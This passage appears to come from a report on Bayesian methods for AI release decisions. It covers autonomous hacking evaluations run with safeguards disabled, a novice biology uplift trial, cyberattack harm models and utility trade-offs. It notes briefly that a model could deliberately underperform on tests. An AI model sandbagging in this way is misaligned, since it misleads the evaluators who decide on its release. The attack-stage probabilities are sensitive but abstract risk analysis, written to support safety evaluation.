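AISI has since tested models on harder networks. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished one called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a network with stronger security controls and no planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's count at 12 of 12. That count gives a posterior mean of 0.93 and an interval from 0.75 to 0.998. The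 quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

The narrow interval describes θ under unusual conditions. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions don't widen the interval, because all 12 runs shared them.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) uses TLO as a proxy for hacking ability but warns against reading it as the success rate of real cybercrime. A real attacker must first get into the network, by tricking an employee or exploiting a flaw, whereas TLO provides the same way in each time. If attackers got in one time in five and defenders stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed (both numbers are invented), a success rate of 0.583 on TLO would become 0.058 in real attacks. Both adjustments are uncertain too,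 so an analyst should draw them from distributions along with θ.

### The token budget is part of the result

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a test has to limit how many a model can use. AISI allowed 100 million per run on TLO. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots the number of steps five models completed against the tokens they used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leveled off at a low number of steps and the newer Mythos Preview at a high one. The other three, GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were still making progress when they reached the limit.

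Two of those three are the models that scored 0 of 10. Their posterior mean of 0.083 is an estimate for attackers who stop at 100 million tokens, and it could be far too low for attackers who can pay for a billion. The success rate is a function θ(t) of the token budget t, and a release decision needs its value at the budgets that likely attackers can afford. It measures what almost anyone could do with the model when t is low, and what a rich criminal group or a government could do when t is high.

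No standard correction converts a score at one token budget into a score at another. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by 12 percentage points on average. Raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens increased scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, by 0.3 points. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test that keeps its old limit can understate the capability of each new generation by more than it did the last.

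AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its suite of shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare them over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit makes sense for tracking a trend, but a developer who based a release decision on those scores would underestimate the danger. Better prompts and tools can also raise the estimate of θ, and a model that deliberately underperforms can lower it.

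Feedback also affects a model's score. McFadyen and colleagues let models answer each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, any number of times. Repeated answers added 25 points when the models were told whether each one was right, but only 9 when they weren't. Hackers usually find out at once whether an attack has worked, while someone growing cells in a laboratory may wait days for a result. Tests with feedback are therefore probably closer to the hackers' situation.

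### What zero successes can show

A score of 0 of 10 rules out high values of θ but not moderate ones. To find the largest success rate that would still leave a 5% chance of n failures in a row, set

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small θ the logarithm of 1 − θ is close to −θ. The limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For ten failures, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact solution is 26%. The posterior from a uniform prior puts 95% of its probability below 24%.

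Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a success. These runs are worth paying for only if the result could change the decision.

A 24% limit is high when attackers can try again. After n failures and no successes, a uniform prior gives a probability of

m / (m + n + 1)

that at least one of the next m attempts succeeds. For Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, that is 10/21, or 48%, over ten more runs. A plug-in estimate of θ = 0, the observed score, would give 0%. Plugging in the posterior mean of 0.083 would give 58%, which is too high because it ignores the chance that θ is close to zero and every attempt fails. Averaging over posterior draws gives the correct 48%.

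That figure depends heavily on the prior. If the analyst expects a success rate of around 10% instead of 50%, and still gives the prior the weight of two runs, the posterior mean after ten failures falls from 0.083 to 0.017. The chance of at least one success in the next ten runs falls from 48% to 12%. The same change would lower the posterior mean for the newer Mythos Preview, which had several successes, only from 0.583 to 0.517. Because the prior can decide the result for a model with no successes, a developer who relies on a zero score should publish the prior too.

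### Why a thousand questions may be worth two hundred

Question-and-answer tests look much more precise because they have so many items. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test on which a score above 25% should cause concern. Few people would call a model harmless at 24.9% and risky at 25.1%. With 1,000 independent questions, the posterior probability that θ is above 25% is 48% at the lower score and 54% at the higher one. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model is 100 times the gain from releasing a safe one, the developer should withhold the model at either score. For the probability of danger to be 1% or less, the score would have to be about 22% or lower.

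This assumes that every question is a separate piece of evidence. But test writers often produce several versions of one question, and a model that gets one of them right will probably get the others right as well. If the questions come in groups of size g, and results within a group have correlation ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A thousand questions in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 180.

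Real tests can be about this bad. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of questions in 15 sets from widely used benchmarks and found more clustering than chance would produce in every set. They then built a model that groups similar questions, gives each group one success rate, and averages those rates with equal weight. On four sets of adversarial prompts, they found that the usual methods overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

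At the upper end of that range, the developer in the example would need a score of about 18% instead of 22%. The same effect applies to the rule of three. If a model fails all 100 questions, the rule gives an upper limit of 3% on its success rate, but the limit rises to 17% if those questions carry only as much information as 18 independent ones.

Grouping can also change which model looks better. On one of the sets, Llewellyn and colleagues' two models had raw scores of 0.31 and 0.21. Automatic grouping changed these to 0.26 and 0.24, and grouping by human labels gave 0.20 and 0.23, which reversed the order. Both models were small and old, and similar wording is an imperfect guide to whether two questions need the same skill. Still, a developer who can't group the questions should at least repeat the analysis with a fifth as many questions and check whether the preferred action changes.

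This problem is more extreme for TLO. Its ten runs may be independent readings of θ on one network, but they give no information about how much θ varies between networks. The newer Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs on TLO and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, and the next company's network will differ from both.

### Sharing information between tasks

Suppose a developer runs a model ten times on each of 20 simulated networks and the model never finishes one. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, would give each task its own Beta posterior, sample a success rate θ for every task at once, and calculate whichever summary suits the decision, such as the average, the worst case, or the number of tasks on which θ exceeds some level. The worst case and the count are useful for safety because an average can hide one network that the model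 breaks into easily.

Kher and colleagues treat the tasks as unrelated, which they describe as a practical starting point. With a uniform prior for each of the 20 networks, there is a 4% chance that the model's success rate on any given network is above 25%. The chance that this is true of at least one network is 58%, even though the model failed all 200 runs. Pooling the runs gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the success rate by the rule of three, but only if every network is equally hard.

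*Partial pooling* is a compromise between these two analyses, and the data determine how far it goes towards either one. It is the method that Price and Gelman used for radon in neighboring counties. In the version that Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, set out for AI tests, each task's success rate comes from a shared distribution, Beta(α, β), and α and β are themselves unknown. For given values of α and β, the mean for a task with k successes in n runs is

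(α + k) / (α + β + n)

If the tasks have similar results, the posterior puts more weight on large values of α and β, which pull every estimate strongly towards the common average. It puts more weight on small values if the results vary a lot, and each estimate then stays close to the task's raw score. For example, with α = 3 and β = 7, the common average is 0.3. A task with 4 successes in 5 runs then gets an estimate of 0.47, and a task with 40 in 50 gets 0.72. Both have a raw score of 0.8, but five runs are weak evidence that a task is so much easier than the rest.

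The shared distribution can also influence the estimates too much. Longjohn and colleagues simulated two models, A and B, that differed on only one of three tasks, where B's true success rate was 52.5% and A's was 50%. A standard method couldn't distinguish the models, whereas the hierarchical model correctly ranked B higher. But its priors were already centered on the true rates, and they had the weight of about 4,000 answers, against 200 real ones on that task. A prior this strong can also dominate the result when it is wrong.

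HiBayES extends partial pooling to more complicated tests. Luettgau and colleagues, who work at AISI, built it as a statistical framework with free software. Evaluation data come in layers, with repeated runs of each question, questions within topics, topics within broader domains, and several AI models taking the same tests. HiBayES adds up an effect for each layer:

log(θ / (1 − θ)) = overall level + model effect + domain effect + question effect + …

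The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which keeps θ between 0 and 1 whatever the effects add up to. The effects within a layer are drawn from a common distribution, and the analysis estimates its spread along with the other parameters.

Separate error bars for each test need about 20 to 30 results per group, by Luettgau and colleagues' rule of thumb. HiBayES can give stable estimates with fewer because it also uses results from related groups, which matters when a single attempt at a task can cost hundreds of dollars. Its layers also show where the uncertainty comes from, which separate error bars can't. If results vary mostly between runs of the same task, the developer should run each task more times, but if they vary mostly between tasks, it should add new tasks. The model can also include separate effects for testing conditions, so it can estimate how much a better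 set of tools improves results.

For a release decision, the most useful addition is a prediction for an untested task. The analyst draws a new task effect from the shared distribution and calculates θ for it. Repeating this for every posterior draw gives a distribution that includes the differences between tasks, which an error bar around the TLO score leaves out. But with only two or three simulated networks, the data provide little information about how much networks differ, so the prior largely determines that spread. The tested networks also have to resemble the ones that attackers would face.

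### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A more direct way to measure the ability that matters is to give people the AI and see what they achieve. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

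From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Everyone had safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence: handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus).

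Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) succeeded, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial could also easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

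A hierarchical model combined this evidence by pooling the tasks and allowing for differences in skill between participants. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

Pooling results across tasks changes the estimate a great deal. Separate beta-binomial models for the two groups, using only the main outcome, give a 36% probability that AI helped people finish the core tasks. The hierarchical model gives 78% for the same outcome because it pulls the estimate toward the results on tasks where the AI group did better. Pooling is reasonable if AI helps with different laboratory tasks to a similar degree. The trial gives some reason to doubt that, since the AI models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences wrong.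 Hong and colleagues also chose the hierarchical analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than one they had registered beforehand.

### Using the trial in a release decision

Suppose novices make 100 attempts at a task and 10 would succeed without AI. Under the posterior, the expected number of successes with AI is 14.2, with a 95% interval from 7.4 to 26.2. A developer who read only the main result might instead enter zero for AI's help to novices. If harm rises in proportion to the number of successes, the developer needs only the expected number to make the decision.

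Suppose instead that the developer calls a model dangerous if it at least doubles a novice's chance of success. A lognormal curve fitted to the published interval gives a probability of about 13% that the model is dangerous. By the b/(b + L) rule, the developer should release the model only if the loss from releasing a dangerous one is less than about seven times the gain from releasing a safe one. A statistically insignificant result therefore does not show that a model is safe to release.

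A benchmark-only estimate would probably have been wrong in the other direction. Leading models were already outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. Those tests have enough questions to give a narrow posterior for θ, but that posterior describes how well a model answers questions written by experts. Novices may not know what to ask, and they may not notice when an answer is wrong. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

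Expert predictions were also too high. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core tasks, a difference of 15 completions per 100 people. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% completion rate by the hierarchical model's ratio for the core tasks, 1.32, gives a difference of about two per 100.

The trial still measured only part of the ability that matters. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. More practiced users might also have benefited more from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

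The trial is also old for this field. The last models added were GPT-5, on August 7, and Claude Opus 4.1, on August 18, four days before it ended. It doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6, or the GPT-6 Astra models.

An analyst assessing a newer model can still start from the trial, but has to widen the distribution. Suppose the newer model's true ratio could plausibly be up to 2.7 times higher or lower than the trial suggests. The probability that the model at least doubles a novice's chance of success then rises from 13% to about 27%, even without assuming that newer models are more helpful. If the analyst also expects the newer model to raise the ratio by 30%, the probability is about 43%.

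## From capability to harm, benefit and utility

To compare releasing a model with withholding it, a developer has to translate a posterior distribution for capability into harms and benefits, such as deaths and dollars. That requires estimating how often people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed, how much damage they would do, and what everyone else would gain from using it.

### The expected-harm equation

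Most attempts to estimate the harm start from one multiplication. For a given type of attack, or *pathway*, the expected harm per year is

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the totals with and without it, summed over all pathways:

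added harm = Σ (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

The subscript 1 marks the values with AI and 0 the values without it.

Anterola and colleagues give starting values for ransomware attacks on large companies: 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, with each successful attack costing $4 million. The total is $100 billion a year. If AI led to 10% more attempts and raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, the total would be 55,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $132 billion, so AI would add $32 billion. Most of that increase would come from the higher success rate, which a developer would miss if it looked only for new attackers.

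### Chains of steps and alternative routes

P is hard to estimate directly because an attack has several steps, and usually all of them must succeed. The probability of the whole attack is then the product of the steps' probabilities. Anterola and colleagues illustrate this with the takeover of a company's network:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|
| Getting in | 0.60 |
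| Running malicious code | 0.50 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 0.70 |
| Moving to other machines | 0.65 |
| Collecting data | 0.90 |
| Getting the data out | 0.85 |
| Doing damage or collecting money | 0.80 |
| Whole attack | 0.084 |

Small improvements compound in a chain like this. If AI made each step 10% more likely to succeed, the whole attack would become nearly twice as likely to succeed, at 16%, even though tests of separate skills might show nothing alarming. Help with any one step can raise the attack's chance of success only up to a limit. Making data collection certain would make the attack only 11% more likely to succeed, whereas making malicious code certain to run would double its chance.

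The probability of each step has to be conditional on success in the earlier steps. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The chance that an attacker completes both steps is 41% on average. Multiplying the average success rate of each step, 50%, gives only 25%, because it ignores the fact that the attackers who get past the first step are mostly the skilled ones.

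Alternative routes combine differently. If an attacker can get in by tricking an employee, with probability p, or by exploiting a software flaw, with probability q, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p at 0.4 and q at 0.3, this is 58%. If AI doubled p to 0.8, the total would rise to 86%, an increase of about half. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also allow for routes that exclude each other. For example, an attacker who smuggles data out through an insider may not be able to risk sending it over the network as well.

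### What public access to Mythos Preview might cost

Anterola and colleagues apply the expected-harm equation to a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. They start from worldwide cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year, as estimated by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $500 billion includes spending on defense but excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

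They divide the $500 billion among ten pathways, from mass phishing by amateurs to attacks on a whole country's systems by foreign governments. For each pathway they calculate

added harm = q × N₀ × P₁ × h

where q is the number of extra attempts that AI makes possible, as a share of the existing ones. For ransomware against large companies, q is 10% and P₁ is 0.6, the model's completion rate on the TLO network. That gives $12 billion. The ten pathways together come to $67.9 billion a year for a model that anyone can use.

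Other release conditions multiply each pathway by an exposure factor, s:

s = access × capability × throughput × detection failure + leakage

The first four terms are the attackers who can get in, the model's abilities, the volume of use, and the misuse that nobody catches, each as a fraction of its level under public access. Leakage covers theft and insiders.

| Release condition | Exposure factor | Added harm per year | With a baseline of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
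|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $136 billion | $27 billion to $272 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $68 billion | $14 billion to $136 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39 billion | $8 billion to $79 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

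The factor for vetted users varies so much because a government can pose as a legitimate customer far more easily than an amateur can.

To keep the added harm under $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of its level under public access. For $500 million, the limit is about 0.7%. Anterola and colleagues present these as targets for an auditor to check and don't claim that any existing safeguards meet them. The 1.5% figure depends on the baseline: a baseline of $100 billion would make it about 7%, and $1 trillion would make it 0.7%.

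Anterola and colleagues warn that most of the inputs are their own priors and that nobody should use them in a release decision without independent validation. They chose the values for the ten pathways to make the total $500 billion, and they cite no evidence for the exposure factors. They also use single values throughout, whereas a full analysis would average over many draws. They do not explain the sevenfold gap between their two estimates of the same success rate, which are 0.084 from the chain of steps above and 0.6 from the TLO score.

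Using 0.084 in place of 0.6 lowers the total only from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, because nearly three quarters of the harm comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes that don't depend on the TLO score. By this calculation, a model that never finished TLO would still add about $50 billion. No TLO score could therefore bring the harm from public access below the $1 billion benchmark, so that benchmark can't be used to set a threshold score. The benchmark is also a poor comparison for the total because it comes from California's definition of a single catastrophic incident, while the $67.9 billion covers a year of mostly small ones, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge.

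They propose a separate trigger that doesn't use the dollar figures: a developer should add safeguards once a model's TLO completion rate is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of an exact confidence interval is above zero. They chose this test so that one lucky run wouldn't trigger safeguards, but a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero.

Two simplifications push the dollar estimate in opposite directions. First, it leaves out defensive uses of AI, which are probably most advanced against phishing and similar crimes. If better defenses cancelled half of the harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $43 billion. Second, it applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing attackers also used the model and improved to the same rates, the added harm would be about $164 billion. Under all of these changes, the estimate still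 supports the claim that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, but it doesn't support a more precise figure.

### Why the biology version has no number

Anterola and colleagues set up the same equation for biological weapons, with harm measured in casualties, but give no result. Hacking happens constantly, so researchers can use surveys and breach reports to correct a bad estimate of N, P or h. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that N is effectively zero in the modern record. Nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and h is a hypothetical casualty count. Experts can estimate a probability for each stage, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against.

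Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Language models help most with information, while other stages need materials, equipment and practical skill. If planning already succeeds half the time, even perfect help with it can only double the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Help with a stage that succeeds 1% of the time could raise that chance far more. There is more than one way to obtain materials or spread an agent, so treating either as a single hard step understates the risk. Laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are also making some of the physical stages easier, so those stages may not stay hard.

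The laboratory trial with novices estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, which could serve as one factor in this chain. The trial provides no evidence about how many people would try. A developer that releases a model anyway is acting as if the expected harm were smaller than the benefit, even if it never writes down a value for N.

### Bayesian networks, and inputs that move together

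A chain of steps is a simple case of a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of uncertain quantities and the influences between them. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to set risk thresholds, with phishing as their example. Each *node* is a variable, such as the quality of AI-written messages or the volume of attacks. Each *edge* is an arrow from one variable to another it influences, with a table of probabilities for the second variable for each value of the first.

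In a hypothetical network, the starting node is whether criminals have an AI that writes phishing messages as well as an expert. Arrows run from this node to the number of phishing attempts and to their success rate.

| Criminals have expert-level AI | Probability | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 2 million | 10% | 200,000 |
| No | 70% | 1 million | 4% | 40,000 |
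| Average | | 1.3 million | 5.8% | 88,000 |

Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives about 75,000 successful attacks, which is too low because attempts and success rate share a cause and are high or low together. Drawing each one separately would sometimes pair the low success rate with the high number of attempts, which never happens in this example. A simulation therefore has to draw correlated inputs jointly. Drawing them separately changes the average, so the mistake matters even when utility is linear in harm and the spread of the distribution is irrelevant.

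The network can also learn from evidence. Suppose reported phishing rises sharply, and that such a rise has an 80% chance of happening if criminals have the AI and a 20% chance if they don't. The probability that they have it goes from 30% to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

and the expected number of successful attacks goes from 88,000 to about 141,000.

Jackson and colleagues collect evidence of this kind. Recorded phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in messages from a fully automated system, the same share as for messages from human experts. For ordinary phishing messages, the share was 12%. The experiment is much better evidence about AI, because recorded attacks could have risen for other reasons.

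Jackson and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the method. Simple networks often represent each step as a success or a failure, which leaves out partial successes. Industry reports may exaggerate threats to help sell security products. Both the arrows and the numbers go out of date, so someone has to keep revising the whole network. A network also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

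### Asking experts, then simulating

When data are missing, analysts ask experts for probabilities in a structured way, a practice known as *expert elicitation*. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts the method of Murray and colleagues among a small number of publications on which the modeling of AI risks now rests. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each one into attackers, attempts, steps and damage.
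3. Estimate the values without AI.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that bear on each value.
5. Ask experts how each value would change with an AI that reached a given level on those tests.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

Step 5 links capability to harm. An expert sees a test problem and answers a question such as "If this were the hardest problem an AI could reliably solve, how likely would a criminal group be to develop this malware with its help?" For each value, the expert gives the lowest and highest plausible figures, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 baseline probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

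The program fits a distribution to each answer. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, it uses one whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. If an expert thinks there are most likely 10 attackers, and the limits are 5 and 100, the mean is about 24. A plug-in estimate of 10 would leave out more than half of the expected harm.

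In each round of the simulation, the program picks one expert at random and draws every value from that expert's distributions, which keeps each expert's beliefs together. Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts with a 1% success rate, and another expects 1,000 attempts with a 10% success rate. Using one expert per round gives an average of 50.5 successes. Choosing an expert separately for each value gives 30.25, which is 40% lower. Murray and colleagues point out that the method still leaves out an important link, which is that more people will probably attempt an attack if it becomes more likely to work.

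In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. One scenario alone, ransomware against small businesses, required 50 sets of estimates from each participant. For the other eight scenarios, they used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different experts.

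On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimates implied a far larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low. The human experts weren't entirely reliable either. One gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they ignored the baseline.

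AI available in late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage by governments and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder these attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than in the baseline. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if nothing else changes, so part of the apparent improvement came from how they expressed their uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

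### Putting benefits on the same scale

Whether a developer counts benefits as well as harms depends on which tradition of risk management it follows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000 defines risk broadly enough to include opportunities, while ISO/IEC Guide 51 covers only harm. The paper gives priority to Guide 51 because its subject is safety. An expected-utility calculation needs both benefits and harms, since counting only harms would always favor withholding the system.

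The benefit of a release is what people would lose if the developer withheld the model. If they would simply use a competitor's model, that loss may be small. The competitor argument in Anthropic's policy subtracted the share m of the harm that other companies' models would cause anyway. The same reasoning applies to the benefit. If f is the share of the benefit that people would get from other models, the cutoff on the probability of danger is

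p < (1 − f)b / ((1 − f)b + (1 − m)L)

When f and m are equal, they cancel, and the cutoff returns to b/(b + L). If L is 100 times b, a company that subtracts 90% of the harm and none of the benefit gets a cutoff of 9%. If it also subtracts 90% of the benefit, the cutoff is 1% again. Competitors therefore justify a riskier release only when they would supply a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. This could happen if a competitor's model had weak safeguards but was less useful to honest customers.

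Putting deaths and money on the same scale requires a value for a life, as it did for radon. The two triggers in California's law, 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, imply about $20 million per person. Surveys suggest that Americans value an extra year of life at about six times the average person's annual consumption. At $50,000 a year, that is $300,000 per year of life, or $12 million for someone with 40 years left.

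*Risk aversion* is a preference for a certain loss over a gamble with the same average. Ten certain deaths and a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths have the same expected number of deaths. A developer who thinks the badness of a disaster grows faster than its death toll could score each loss as the number of deaths raised to the power 1.2. The ten certain deaths then score 16, and the gamble averages 63, about four times as bad. The analyst has to apply the power to each draw before averaging, because applying it to the average number of deaths would give both options the same score.

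### Whose utility

A company and the public can disagree about a release even if they agree on every probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would earn its developer $5 billion and give society $20 billion in benefits, profit included. A disaster would cost society $10 trillion, but the company can't lose more than its own value of $1 trillion. By the b/(b + L) rule, the company would release the model if the probability of disaster were below 0.5%, but society would want it released only if that probability were below 0.2%.

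For smaller harms, the company's bias is toward too much caution. If the worst case were a $100 billion loss that the company had to pay in full, its cutoff would be 4.8% and society's 17%, because the company would pay for all of the harm but keep only a quarter of the benefit.

The company's own utility function is the wrong one to use for the largest risks. Jackson and colleagues describe most AI cyber risks as involuntary, because the people who control the risks are not the people who bear them, and public opinion may take a long time to change safety standards. A developer can promise to use society's utility function, but outsiders can check this only if the developer publishes the values it used.

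### How curvature changes the tolerable risk

When the benefits are very large, the shape of the utility function can matter more than the estimated danger. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, built a model of how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains its simplest version. Society can run a powerful AI for T years and then shut it down. Consumption grows at a rate g only while the AI runs, and each year of running it brings a probability δ of human extinction.

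A person's utility from consumption c, measured relative to today's level, is

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

or ū + ln c when γ is 1. The constant ū sets the value of being alive. The *curvature* γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ at 0, every dollar is worth the same.

Let v be the value of a year of life, in years' worth of consumption. Running the AI a little longer gains g and costs δ × v, so society should stop when

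v = g / δ

Today v is about 6. With growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1%, a year of AI adds 10% to consumption, and the risk is equivalent to losing 6%, so society should turn the AI on. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%. If γ is 1 or more, v rises as people get richer, because staying alive becomes worth more to them than buying more things. Society should then never turn the AI on at a 2% risk, and at a 1% risk it should turn the AI off when v reaches 10. The higher γ is, the sooner that happens.

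| Curvature γ | Best running time | Total extinction risk accepted | Largest one-time risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forever | Approaches 100% | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 40 years | 33% | Anything below 100% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2.4% | 7.7% |

The facts about the AI are the same in every row, yet the acceptable risk is about 14 times higher with γ at 1 than at 3. The last column shows the case where the AI delivers unlimited consumption immediately. With γ at 2, utility is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, so even unlimited consumption would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

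The row for γ = 0 shows the problem with doing the analysis entirely in dollars. Counting each dollar equally is reasonable when a release would make people slightly richer. But an analyst who did the same for a technology that might multiply the world's income, while keeping a fixed price for a life, would conclude that the AI should be run for so long that it would almost certainly kill everyone.

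The simple model assumes no growth without AI, which exaggerates the benefit. In one case in the forum summary, allowing for 2% growth without AI cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. Medical benefits, however, strengthen the case for running AI. Lives saved are in the same units as lives lost, so an AI that made the population grow by 0.5% a year would offset half of a 1% extinction risk, and the curvature of the utility function would not shrink that benefit.

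### Absolute and marginal risk

*Absolute risk* is the total risk that people face. *Marginal risk* is the part that one model adds, and it depends on the baseline used for comparison. Murray and colleagues use a world without AI as the baseline. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biological weapons used the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's policy uses other companies' current models.

Comparing against a fixed baseline, such as 2021, includes all the risk added since then. If the baseline includes the newest models, it rises with every release. Jackson and colleagues object that companies that compare new models with older AI may come to treat rising danger as normal progress.

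Suppose companies may release any model that adds less than 10% to the existing risk, and each new model adds 5%. Every release passes. After 24 releases, the total risk is

1.05²⁴ = 3.2

times what it was at the start. A limit on absolute risk at 1.5 times the starting level would have stopped the ninth release. Open weights make the problem worse, because nobody can recall them, and the baseline can't go back down.

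Marginal risks can sum to zero while the absolute risk is large. If two models could each give an attacker all the help needed, removing only one would change nothing, so each has a marginal risk of zero even though removing both would eliminate the danger.

The baseline can also shift unintentionally. Anterola and colleagues use their $500 billion estimate as the level of cybercrime without AI, but it dates from early 2026. By then, criminals had already used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month, as Jackson and colleagues describe. The baseline therefore probably already includes some harm from AI, and each new survey of cybercrime will include more.

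The right comparison depends on what the decision maker controls. A company that can't influence its competitors should count only the marginal harms and benefits of its own model, because its choice changes nothing else. A regulator that can restrain every company at once should compare the world with all of their models to the world without any of them.

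## A worked example: broad release, gated access or withholding

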